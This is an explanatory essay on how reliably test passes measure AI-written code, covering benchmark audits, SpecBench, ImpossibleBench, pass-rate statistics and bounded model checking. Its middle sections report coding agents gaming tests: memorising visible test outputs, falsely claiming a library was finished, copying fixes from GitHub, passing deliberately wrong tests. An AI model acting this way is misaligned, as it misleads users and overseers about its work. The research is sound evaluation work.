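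Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the benchmark's 642 tasks, and the lowest-scoring of the 11 systems scores 87.2%. The revised tests therefore seldom reject the best agents' patches, but a score near 100% is only weak evidence that nearly all of those patches are correct.

The revision also shows how much internet access can affect scores. One model copied the original fix from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those tasks still passed when GitHub was blocked. Dan and colleagues describe a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

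### Audits with other ways of choosing cases

The company Datacurve avoided the selection problem in OpenAI's first audit by choosing its tasks at random. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Based on those judgments, the benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. For a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

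Researchers can use rates like these to correct a score for the checker's errors, but 30 tasks are a small sample, and the judge can make mistakes too. The 8.5% is a share of wrong patches, so it is not comparable with SWE-ABS's 19.78%, which is a share of accepted patches.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a benchmark that evaluates test suites instead of patches. Each task has a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones, so the benchmark can show whether a generated suite accepts incorrect patches or rejects correct ones. Its builders started with 1,144 tasks, including all 731 public tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and used a language model to exclude those whose own tests were weak or tied to one implementation.

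*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a stricter standard of evidence in its audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. A model's judgment alone is not enough to call a test faulty. If Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol flags a test as possibly too strict, coding agents write patches that follow the task description but differ from the original fix in the detail the test may be wrong to require. The test counts as too strict only if it rejects such a patch. A test counts as too weak only if a specific patch passes it and a counterexample shows that the patch is wrong.

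When a test was too strict, the researchers usually tried to repair the task by adding the missing requirement to its description. They kept a repair only if two models agreed that the new text did not reveal the solution and the task then passed a full repeat of the audit. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 met both conditions. The researchers removed the tasks they could not repair.

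## Hidden tests for agents that work towards visible ones

Agents that attempt SWE-bench tasks never see the tests that score them. In everyday work, a coding agent can usually run a project's tests, and it revises its code until they pass. A program that passes a test its programmer never saw probably handles similar inputs too. A pass is weaker evidence of this when the agent stops only once the test passes, because the agent was likely to reach a pass whether or not its code handles anything else. Training against an attacker, as Code-A1 does, supplies new tests as the code improves, but most agents work towards a fixed set.

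### Choosing among many attempts

A test loses value even if the generator learns nothing from it. Suppose a generator writes programs independently and submits the first one that passes. A share q of its programs are correct and always pass, and each wrong program passes with probability f. By the same reasoning as for a program that survives an attack, the chance that an accepted program is correct is

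q / (q + (1 − q)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Extra attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change the chance that the first one to pass is correct. With q = 0.10 and f = 0.05, 10% of all programs are correct and pass, while 4.5% are wrong and pass, so 69% of accepted programs are correct.

| Attempts allowed | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program | Submits a correct program if the test were perfect |
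|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 41% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 88% |
| No limit | 69% | 31% | 100% |

With five attempts, the imperfect test does nearly as well as a perfect one, and the difference becomes large only with more attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves this pattern in general and calls the limit on performance a precision ceiling. The ceiling is lower if the test also rejects some correct programs. Taking a majority vote over several runs of an inconsistent checker raises the ceiling only if voting reduces wrong acceptances relative to correct ones.

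*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used HumanEval's tests to accept programs and the larger HumanEval+ suite to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

In practice, accepted programs also become less likely to be correct as the number of attempts grows, because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so programs accepted later come mostly from hard ones. On a task with q = 0.01 and the same f, only 17% of accepted programs are correct. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated when to stop if a wrong program does harm. When that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts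 or fewer for each of the four models compared.

### Revising the code until it passes

An agent that reads the test's error messages can change its code specifically to pass that test, which may raise f well above its value for independent attempts. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied this on 449 tasks. For each bug report, one existing system wrote a patch and another wrote a test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test without revision, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. In the other 220 tasks, the model then had up to 15 rounds to revise the patch or the test. This produced 22 more passes, but 14 of those (63.6%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the failure rates were 33.0% for patches that passed without revision and 59.1% for those that passed after it.

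The comparison probably overstates the harm done by revision, because the tasks that needed it were likely harder. The generated tests could also be wrong, and Ahmed and colleagues did not separate faulty tests from faulty patches. In one Django task, the admin page had to display stored data as JSON. The generated test checked only one value. The revised patch handled that value but showed a placeholder for any data it could not convert to JSON. A hidden test required the page to show such data in its original form, although the bug report does not mention this case.

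Telling the model only whether it had passed, without showing it the test, did not clearly help. Of the 18 revised patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got to pass this way, 13 failed the hidden tests.

### SpecBench's two test suites

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, extended the question to whole programs. Their benchmark, which appeared in May 2026, has 30 tasks. The smallest is a parser for JSON, with a reference version of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a specification in ordinary language, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering a single feature. It can run these tests as often as its budget allows. An average of 93 held-out tests per task combine the same features. The reference program passes both suites, so the two can be satisfied together. The measure is

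gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests separately check SELECT (which chooses columns), JOIN (which combines two tables), GROUP BY (which collects rows into groups) and HAVING (which filters the groups). A held-out test may need all four, for example to find departments whose average salary exceeds some amount when salaries and department names are in different tables. One agent wrote separate code for each feature. Its GROUP BY code could not find columns that JOIN had brought in, so combined queries failed. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. This task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points.

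Every model could bring its visible score close to 100%. For Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the average gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points under each of three methods for deciding which version of the program to develop further. Weaker models had similar visible scores but lower held-out scores. More rounds of development did not reliably close the gap.

Gaps were larger on larger programs, but this relationship is weaker than the abstract implies. According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the main text, the figure is about 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, so it describes the worst runs rather than typical ones. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some of its apparent effect may also come from the programming language,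 since seven of the nine smallest tasks use Python and all of the largest use C or Go.

The most extreme result was a supposed C compiler that only stored the visible tests' inputs with the right output for each. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method selected programs by their visible score, so it discarded this better version.

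### Gaming the tests or failing at a harder task

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, a term that usually means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The memorising compiler fits that description. The SQL program may not, because queries that combine features may be harder to support, and an agent that tried and failed to support them would produce the same gap.

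They reply that the held-out tests add no new requirements. The specification given to the agent already requires the combinations and states that people will use the features together, so a program that meets it should pass both suites. This is a good reason to count the failures as real errors and to distrust the visible score. It doesn't explain why the errors occurred, because a clearly stated requirement can still be difficult to meet.

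Other parts of the study support the difficulty explanation. Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the faulty programs had features that failed to work together or missed unusual cases. They write that the SQL program's failure was not deliberate reward hacking, which is hard to reconcile with calling the whole gap "reward hacking".

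They also added combined tests to the visible suite. The average SQL gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could support combined queries once the visible tests included them. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are "genuinely difficult". The gap is also hard to interpret in this experiment, because harder visible tests can lower the visible score, which narrows the gap even if the program has not improved.

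A useful comparison is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision without using SpecBench's tests. The model worked towards a standard collection of more than 900 C programs instead. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The 14.5-point gap therefore can't come from gaming the visible tests. Nearly all of it came from invalid C programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The held-out suite has 61 such tests, whereas the visible tests cover features of valid programs.

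The same compiler passed more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combine features. A well-built compiler can therefore handle such combinations, so the median gap of 55 points for agents in one set of runs needs further explanation. But the comparison favors this compiler, because half of the held-out tests (150 of 299) come from the collection it was developed to pass. If it passed all 150, it passed only about two-thirds of the rest.

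### An experiment that could separate the two

A better experiment would also hold out some tests of single features. The gap could then be split into two parts:

gap = (visible single − hidden single) + (hidden single − hidden combined)

The first bracket compares visible and hidden tests of the same difficulty, provided that the visible ones are chosen at random. A large difference there would show that the code overfits the tests the agent could run. The second bracket compares two sets of hidden tests. A large difference there would show that combinations are harder for the finished program.

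Even the second difference might be related to the visible tests, because an agent may neglect combinations that those tests don't reward. A separate group of agents should therefore work from the specification alone, with the same budget. If their programs do just as badly on combined features, the more likely explanation is that combining features is difficult. If their programs do better, the visible tests have drawn effort away from the real task.

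Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, use a similar comparison to measure how much a shortcut inflates a score. They take the score with the shortcut and subtract the score on the same task without it, which may come from a paired rerun. They also note that a score can mislead even when the agent does not behave strategically.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) took hard contest problems and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On 145 problems with unambiguous tests, the share of solutions that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one was 4.2% for Claude Code, 1.4% for Codex and 0.7% for Gemini CLI. Some of these solutions were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. Three of Claude Code's other solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones, with a shortcut that does not solve the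 problem in general, so hidden tests can miss such shortcuts as well as flag honest attempts.

These small differences suggest that SpecBench's large gaps depend more on the type of test than on whether the agent saw it. The evidence is indirect, because contest problems need far less code and the agents ran older models.

Code can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones when the agent has made no revisions. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed all visible tests failed hidden ones. In one set of 55 programs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all passed the visible tests immediately, so the model revised none of them, yet five failed hidden tests. More rounds of feedback could not have helped, because no visible test failed. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found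 that most runs scored at least slightly worse on held-out data. The median gap was significantly larger for runs that an AI judge labelled as reward hacking, but the judge had seen the held-out scores, which may have influenced its labels.

### The same task with and without a test runner

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, June 2026) varied whether agents could run the tests. The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table, written for the web framework React, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The original program served as the specification. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a demonstration page, which was supposed to use the library. Agents with access to the suite could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

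GitHub's Copilot CLI attempted the task three times with each of two models under three conditions: without a test runner, with one, and with one plus a warning to treat it as an aid and not as the goal. Ma and colleagues then checked whether four parts of the table, including sorting and selection, ran on the library's code. The last column counts the parts that did not, either because the demonstration page had its own copy of the code or because the library lacked that part.

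| Model | Test runner | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Parts not running on the library (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

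The GPT-5.5 run that passed 161 tests had access to the runner but never ran the suite. The 11 runs that used the runner each passed at least 221 tests, but seven of them left part of the library unused or missing. One agent reported that it had finished a set of reusable components, but it had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

Ma and colleagues confirmed which code was running by replacing library functions with ones that do nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed because the demonstration page had its own resizing code. The same change to a library that was in use made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

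Difficulty is a poor explanation for the missing libraries, because both models built real ones in all six runs without a test runner. With access to the tests, the models brought the table's behaviour much closer to the original but less often met the requirement for a reusable library, which the tests did not check. Four of Claude's six runs met both requirements, so this trade-off is not inevitable.

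The comparison is weakened because none of the agents without a test runner made a demonstration page, so the researchers wrote one for each library. Those runs could have revealed a missing library but not an unused one. The study's 18 runs on a single task show that this behaviour occurs but not how common it is. Ma and colleagues do not call it reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them all. Under SpecBench's definition, a program that passes visible tests but fails another stated requirement would count as reward hacking.

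### Tests that no correct program can pass

Another way to rule out difficulty as the explanation is to include a test that contradicts the task. A correct program must fail that test, so a program that passes every test was written to fit the tests rather than the instructions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) used this design in two of its eight settings. Each coding problem had one deliberately wrong test. The model had three attempts, saw the expected output after each one, and could stop without submitting any code. The other settings included a sales assistant that could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale.

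Every model tested exploited the scoring in most of the eight settings. The study also compared four pairs of models in which the second had received reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming was 32% to 170% higher after that training, with the largest increases in coding tasks. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models had more trouble with the complicated tasks. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed the scoring more at the high setting than at the low one, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Explicit instructions not to exploit the scoring reduced the rate for most models but did not eliminate it.

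None of the eight settings involved a long coding task, the kind on which SpecBench found its largest gaps. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), an earlier benchmark with the same design, covers somewhat larger programs. It uses contest problems and SWE-bench tasks whose tests were changed to conflict with the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the equivalent contest problems. GPT-5 had been instructed to stop and report faulty tests, so these passes were not honest attempts to follow an unclear request.

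Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing several attempts with feedback raised the models' average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Letting the agent stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

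These experiments show that models sometimes satisfy a test at the expense of the task. They don't show how much of SpecBench's gap comes from this behavior, because an agent that would exploit a contradictory test may still make an honest attempt when the tests are sound.

Behaviour also changes quickly between models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents had passed tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro. It counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection to the grade. Other passes that did not reflect a real solution, including wrong patches that weak tests had accepted, went into a separate category. SpecBench's gap does not distinguish violations from these other passes.

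Violations occurred in 73% of the compared tasks for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% with GPT-6 Astra. An agent that stops cheating may fail a task and drop out of the comparison, but this explains little of the change for Claude, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Some of the decline may be due to the test conditions, since the agents did not all have the same access to the internet or to the projects' histories, where many of them had found the solutions.

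## How to read a pass rate

Hidden tests keep an agent from fitting its code to the tests, but the score is only a count of passes. With a few short calculations, a reader can estimate from that count how many programs are correct or how often one of them will fail.

### No failures in n tests

Suppose a program passes n tests, and the tester drew the inputs independently and at random from those the program will meet in use. The formula that Amrollahi and colleagues used gives the chance that a program with failure rate ε passes all of them. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on ε with 95% confidence:

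(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 1%. After only 10, it could still be as high as 26%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to safety tests of AI models and reports that a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

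The bound also applies to a random sample of outputs that people have checked. In the CodeHacker study, experts inspected 600 randomly chosen hacks and found all of them valid. If the experts made no mistakes, the bound implies that at most about 0.5% of all the hacks in the study were invalid.

### A clean result on adversarial tests

Adversarial tests violate the main assumption behind this bound because they aren't drawn at random from ordinary use. Suppose the program for the maximum of a list passes 300 tests with negative numbers, duplicates and extreme values, all in short lists. It might still fail on every list with more than 1,000 entries. If most users have lists that long, the program fails most of the time, even though the rule of three seemed to limit failures to 1%. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result bounds the failure rate only for the distribution the tests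 came from. Any claim about ordinary use needs a further assumption about how that distribution relates to users' inputs. The same is true of a bad result, since a program that fails half of its adversarial tests may never fail for users whose inputs are all simple.

Adversarial tests are often not independent either. An attacker that chooses each input after seeing the result of the last one has made one attack, no matter how many inputs it tried. Kaur warns that counting these inputs as separate trials is the most likely misuse of the bound.

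A failed attack is still evidence, but the earlier formula for a program that survives one assumed that attacks never break a correct program. Let q₁ be the share of bad programs on which the attack succeeds, and q₀ the share of acceptable ones. An attack might succeed on an acceptable program because its input was invalid, or because the failure is too rare to matter. When an attack fails, the odds that the program is bad change by the factor

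(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the factor is 1/9, so a pass lowers the chance that the program is bad from 50% to 10%. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, the factor is 2/3, and the chance falls only to 40%. The attack's success rate on bad programs is the same in both cases, so that rate alone is not enough to judge how strong the evidence from a pass is.

### Correcting for the checker's errors

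The next calculation concerns a whole set of outputs, such as one program for each problem in a benchmark. Let p be the pass rate and θ the share of outputs that are truly correct. If correct outputs pass at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, then

p = aθ + b(1 − θ), so θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers. Suppose 80% of programs pass and a = 0.95. If b = 0.30, the true share of correct programs is 0.50/0.65, or 77%. If b = 0.60, it is 0.20/0.35, or 57%, so the pass rate alone isn't enough to work out the true share.

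The correction is also less stable when a and b are close, because it divides by the difference between them. Suppose researchers estimate b by running the checker on 100 wrong programs. If 30 pass, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from 21% to 40%, which puts the true share of correct programs between 73% and 80%. If 60 pass, b lies between 50% and 70%, and the true share could be from 41% to 67%. Both ranges leave out the uncertainty in p and a. When a and b are equal, the checker accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, and no correction is possible.

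Even a small b matters when correct outputs are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example from content moderation. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the checker wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of the flagged items are harmless. Similarly, if a model solves 1% of a very hard benchmark and the tests accept 1% of its wrong programs, about half of its passes are wrong.

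### Estimating a and b

The direct way to estimate both rates is to label a random sample of the outputs and see which ones the checker passes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4, which had to decide whether items from two reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so a = 0.871 and b = 0.032. The researchers then used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs came from two human reviewers, but the labelled sample had no such pairs, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for them. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

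An assumption like this can fail visibly. Datacurve's audit of 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks gives a = 0.76 and b = 0.085, so a model whose patches were all correct would score 76%. But the best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, which the correction turns into an impossible 106%. The sample may have been too small, or the top model's correct patches may have passed more often than those in the audit.

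Mutants are an easy way to get wrong programs for estimating b, but real errors may be harder to catch. A mutant usually differs from a correct program by one small change, whereas a model's failed attempt can be a consistent program for the wrong problem. The scores that Endres and colleagues reported for one set of postconditions give b = 0.48 on all the wrong programs, including deliberate errors, but b = 0.60 on failed attempts alone. If p = 0.80 and a = 0.95, the true share is 68% with the first value and 57% with the second. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes the same risk for any convenient sample, which gives the wrong correction if the checker makes more errors on difficult items and the sample has too few of them.

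A grader's error rates can also differ between the models being compared. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), language models graded answers to biology questions. For one grader, the difference a − b was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used shared error rates for both models, one comparison on these questions gave a confident result in favour of the weaker model. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating a − b separately for each model before relying on shared rates.

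Two models with the same a and b can also have different shares of wrong programs among their passes. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.30, 7% of passing programs are wrong if the model is right 80% of the time, and 32% are wrong if it is right 40% of the time. So when Stroebl and colleagues find that weaker models have more wrong programs among their passes, this doesn't show that those models' errors are harder to detect. The pattern came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so strengthening those tests would remove much of the problem.

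### Undecided checks

The correction assumes that every check ends in a pass or a fail, but solvers sometimes give no answer. Suppose a solver accepts 70 of 100 specifications, rejects 10 and leaves 20 undecided. The acceptance rate could be anywhere from 70%, if the solver would have rejected all 20 given enough time, to 90%, if it would have accepted them all. Leaving them out gives 70/80, or 87.5%, which is right only if the undecided specifications would pass at the same rate as the others. This is doubtful, because solvers tend to run out of time on complicated cases. For the specification that Spec-Harness scores at 1.0 on one accepted pair and four undecided ones, the possible range is 20% to 100%.

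These bounds can be very wide. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) tested C++ programs for 851 contest problems with ESBMC, a *bounded model checker*, which considers every possible input but follows each loop for only a fixed number of rounds, in this case ten. Three open-weight models wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the other 1,695. ESBMC looked for memory errors and arithmetic overflow, where a number becomes too large or too small for its variable.

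| Authors | Passed | Failed | Undecided | Pass rate among decided programs | Possible pass rate for all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 1,103 | 1,458 | 4,662 | 43% | 15% to 80% |
| People | 398 | 600 | 697 | 40% | 23% to 65% |
| All | 1,501 | 2,058 | 5,359 | 42% | 17% to 77% |

Among the decided programs, the AI-written ones passed slightly more often, but the bounds are wide enough that either group could be much better than the other.

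Some programs were undecided for reasons unrelated to their quality. At first, ESBMC could not read 90% of the human programs, compared with 23% of those by Gemma 3. Most of the human programs included a popular header file that conflicts with ESBMC's own library, while Gemma never used it. Mahmud and colleagues replaced that header and made two other harmless edits, which raised the share of decided programs from 21.7% to 39.9%. Of the programs still undecided, 3,036 had reached the 60-second limit. Whether a program reaches the limit also depends on how busy the computer is, and two runs with the same settings gave different results for 537 programs. A report should therefore give the number of undecided checks, the reasons for them and the time limit.

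### Many samples of the same problem

Researchers often draw several programs for each problem, and those programs tend to pass or fail together. If a model misunderstands a problem once, it will probably misunderstand it again. Statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*, which for m samples per problem is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between samples of the same problem. Dividing the total number of samples by the design effect gives a rough equivalent number of independent samples.

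Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of 100 problems and 80% of them pass. If all 1,000 results were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. If the correlation between results on the same problem (ρ) is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 programs give as much information as about 182 independent ones and the margin is 5.8 points. If ρ is 1, all ten programs for a problem always get the same result, so nine of them add no information. Sampling more programs per problem makes the pass rate more precise for those 100 problems, but learning more about how the model does on other problems requires testing it on more problems.

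Another method is to resample the problems. A program draws 100 problems at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the samples for each problem it draws. It calculates the pass rate, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used this method to resample 82 scientific papers, keeping each paper's pairs of review items together because pairs about the same paper are related.

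For each problem, Mahmud and colleagues ran up to nine AI-written programs and two human ones with sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for memory and arithmetic errors. The sanitizers flagged 9.3% of the AI-written programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. In a regression that grouped programs by problem and adjusted for the share of tests passed, the odds of an error were 2.15 times as high for the AI-written programs (95% interval 1.52 to 3.03). They repeated the analysis 200 times with two randomly chosen AI-written programs per problem, and the difference was statistically significant every time, so the extra AI-written programs had not created it.

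### Two models on the same problems

Using the same problems for two models removes much of the uncertainty, because the problems on which both pass or both fail do not affect the difference. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 problems and model B solves 385, a difference of three percentage points. If each model had its own random set of 500 problems, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 8 points. With shared problems, the interval depends on how often the two models get different results:

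| Only A solves | Only B solves | Same result | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 475 | 3 points | 1.1 to 4.9 points |
| 70 | 55 | 375 | 3 points | −1.4 to 7.4 points |

In the first row, A wins 20 of the 25 problems on which the models differ, which would be unlikely if they were equally good. In the second, A wins 70 of 125, which could easily be chance. The two leaderboard scores are the same in both rows, so readers need the results for individual problems to tell which case applies.

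*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this idea to decide whether a new version of an AI agent is better than the old one. If the two versions differ on a share d of the tasks and the new one passes a share q of those, the difference in their pass rates is (2q − 1)d. In the first row, q = 0.8 and d = 0.05, which gives 0.03. The method estimates cautious lower limits for d and q and combines them into a lower limit for the improvement. With several samples per problem, researchers can average each model's results on a problem before taking the difference.

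### What each kind of check covers

A proof and a test can both end in a "pass", but they cover different inputs and depend on different assumptions. The table compares four kinds of check. "Model of the language" means the checker's formal description of how the programming language and its libraries behave.

| Check | What a pass covers | Assumption about the specification | Model of the language | Solver | Environment |
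|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | the inputs that the tester ran | the expected outputs are right | not used | not used | the program behaves in use as it did in the test |
| Bounded model checking | every input, up to a fixed number of loop rounds | the checked properties are the ones that matter | must match the real language | must be right | compiler, hardware, time and memory |
| Solver's proof about one fixed case | one input with one output | the recorded output has the right label | must match the real language | must be right | plays no part, because no program runs |
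| Proof for every valid input | every input that meets the precondition | the specification matches the intent | must match the real language | must be right, unless a separate checker confirms the proof | compiler, hardware, time and memory |

A pass covers only what the test checks, even for the inputs that a tester runs. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, 764 AI-written programs and 748 human-written ones gave the right output on every public test. During the same runs, sanitizers still found errors in 14 of these AI-written programs and 27 of the human-written ones.

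A proof about one fixed case can be unreliable if the specification relies on other contracts that contradict each other, because a solver can prove anything from a contradiction, including both a claim and its opposite. When a specification uses helper methods with their own contracts, Misu and colleagues therefore count a check only if the solver proves exactly one of the two.

### Bounded model checking of AI-written code

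In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, ESBMC checked only the first ten rounds of a loop and passed a program with an error in a later round. The program, written by Gemma 3, repeatedly subtracts from a number its smallest divisor above 1 and counts the steps. For a large input, the loop runs more than 2³¹ times and the count no longer fits in its variable. Three of the eight public tests triggered this overflow.

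A bounded model checker can guard against this with an *unwinding assertion*, which fails if a loop could continue past the limit. If the assertion holds for every loop, the limit has left nothing out. Mahmud and colleagues turned this option off, so their passes do not show whether ESBMC followed the loops to the end. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) reran 2,005 bounded checks from existing software projects; 1,948 (97.2%) finished within the time and memory limits. Of those, 1,946 found no violation, and the other two failed only because a loop limit was too low. The much higher completion rate is unsurprising, because developers had written these checks for particular pieces of code.

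A higher limit on loop rounds is not always better. When Mahmud and colleagues doubled both the loop limit and the time limit for the unedited programs, the share with a verdict fell from 21.7% to 16.8%, and the number of failures fell from 1,103 to 832.

A failure can be misleading too. Another program by Gemma 3 reads a whole number n and calculates n − 1. ESBMC reported an overflow when n is the smallest number the variable can hold. The contest problem doesn't allow that input, but the checker had no precondition that ruled it out. Overflow accounted for 1,261 of the 2,058 failures, and many of these may also depend on invalid inputs.

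Sanitizers and ESBMC seldom flagged the same programs. Of 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but both flagged only 120. ESBMC passed 99 of the programs that sanitizers flagged. The two methods also gave different results on whether AI or human code is safer. In a regression on the programs where ESBMC reached a verdict, the odds of an ESBMC failure were about 25% lower for AI-written programs than for human-written ones. Sanitizer errors are better evidence of actual faults because they come from real runs, but the tests may not reach every fault. All three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

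An earlier study, *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024), used ESBMC on a large collection of C programs written by nine language models. Mahmud and colleagues report that ESBMC flagged at least 62% of them. The collection has no human programs for comparison, and ESBMC flagged 60% of the decided human programs in the newer study, so we can learn little about AI in particular from the high rate. The earlier study also notes that ESBMC does not detect design flaws, slow code or programs that do the wrong thing.

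A reported violation can also come from the checker's model of the language rather than the code being checked. *Decalage* (2026) had four small models write C++ code from requirements documents, then ran ESBMC on 293 functions. ESBMC passed 89, reported a violation in 123 and reached no verdict on 81. In 96 of the 123 violations (78%), the reported error was in ESBMC's simplified version of the C++ library, not in the generated code. *Decalage* did not examine the violations individually, so it treats all of them as leads to inspect. Counting every violation as a faulty function would give a failure rate of 58% among the 212 functions with a verdict. Counting only the 27 violations located in the generated code would give 13%.

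### Errors in the solver

Solvers are large programs with bugs of their own. If a solver wrongly reports that no values satisfy a claim's negation, the verifier accepts a false claim. If it wrongly reports that such values exist, the verifier rejects a true claim and may give a false counterexample. If the solver crashes, the check is undecided.

*Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) presents a tool that looks for bugs in a program by making many small changes to existing files and running the program on the results. In six months, the tool found 39 new bugs in Z3 and cvc5, two widely used solvers. Developers confirmed 37 of them and had fixed 26 by publication. One Z3 bug involved a formula that requires two whole numbers whose product is about 6.95, ignoring the sign. No such numbers exist, because the product of two whole numbers is a whole number, but Z3 reported that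 they do. In a verifier, this error would block a valid proof rather than let a false one through.

Most solver bugs don't produce a wrong verdict. *Once4All* (2025) reported 45 bugs in the same two solvers, and developers confirmed 43 of them. Of the 45, 35 were crashes, six were cases where the solver gave values that did not satisfy the formula, and four were wrong verdicts. Most of the bugs affected only development versions, but three in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

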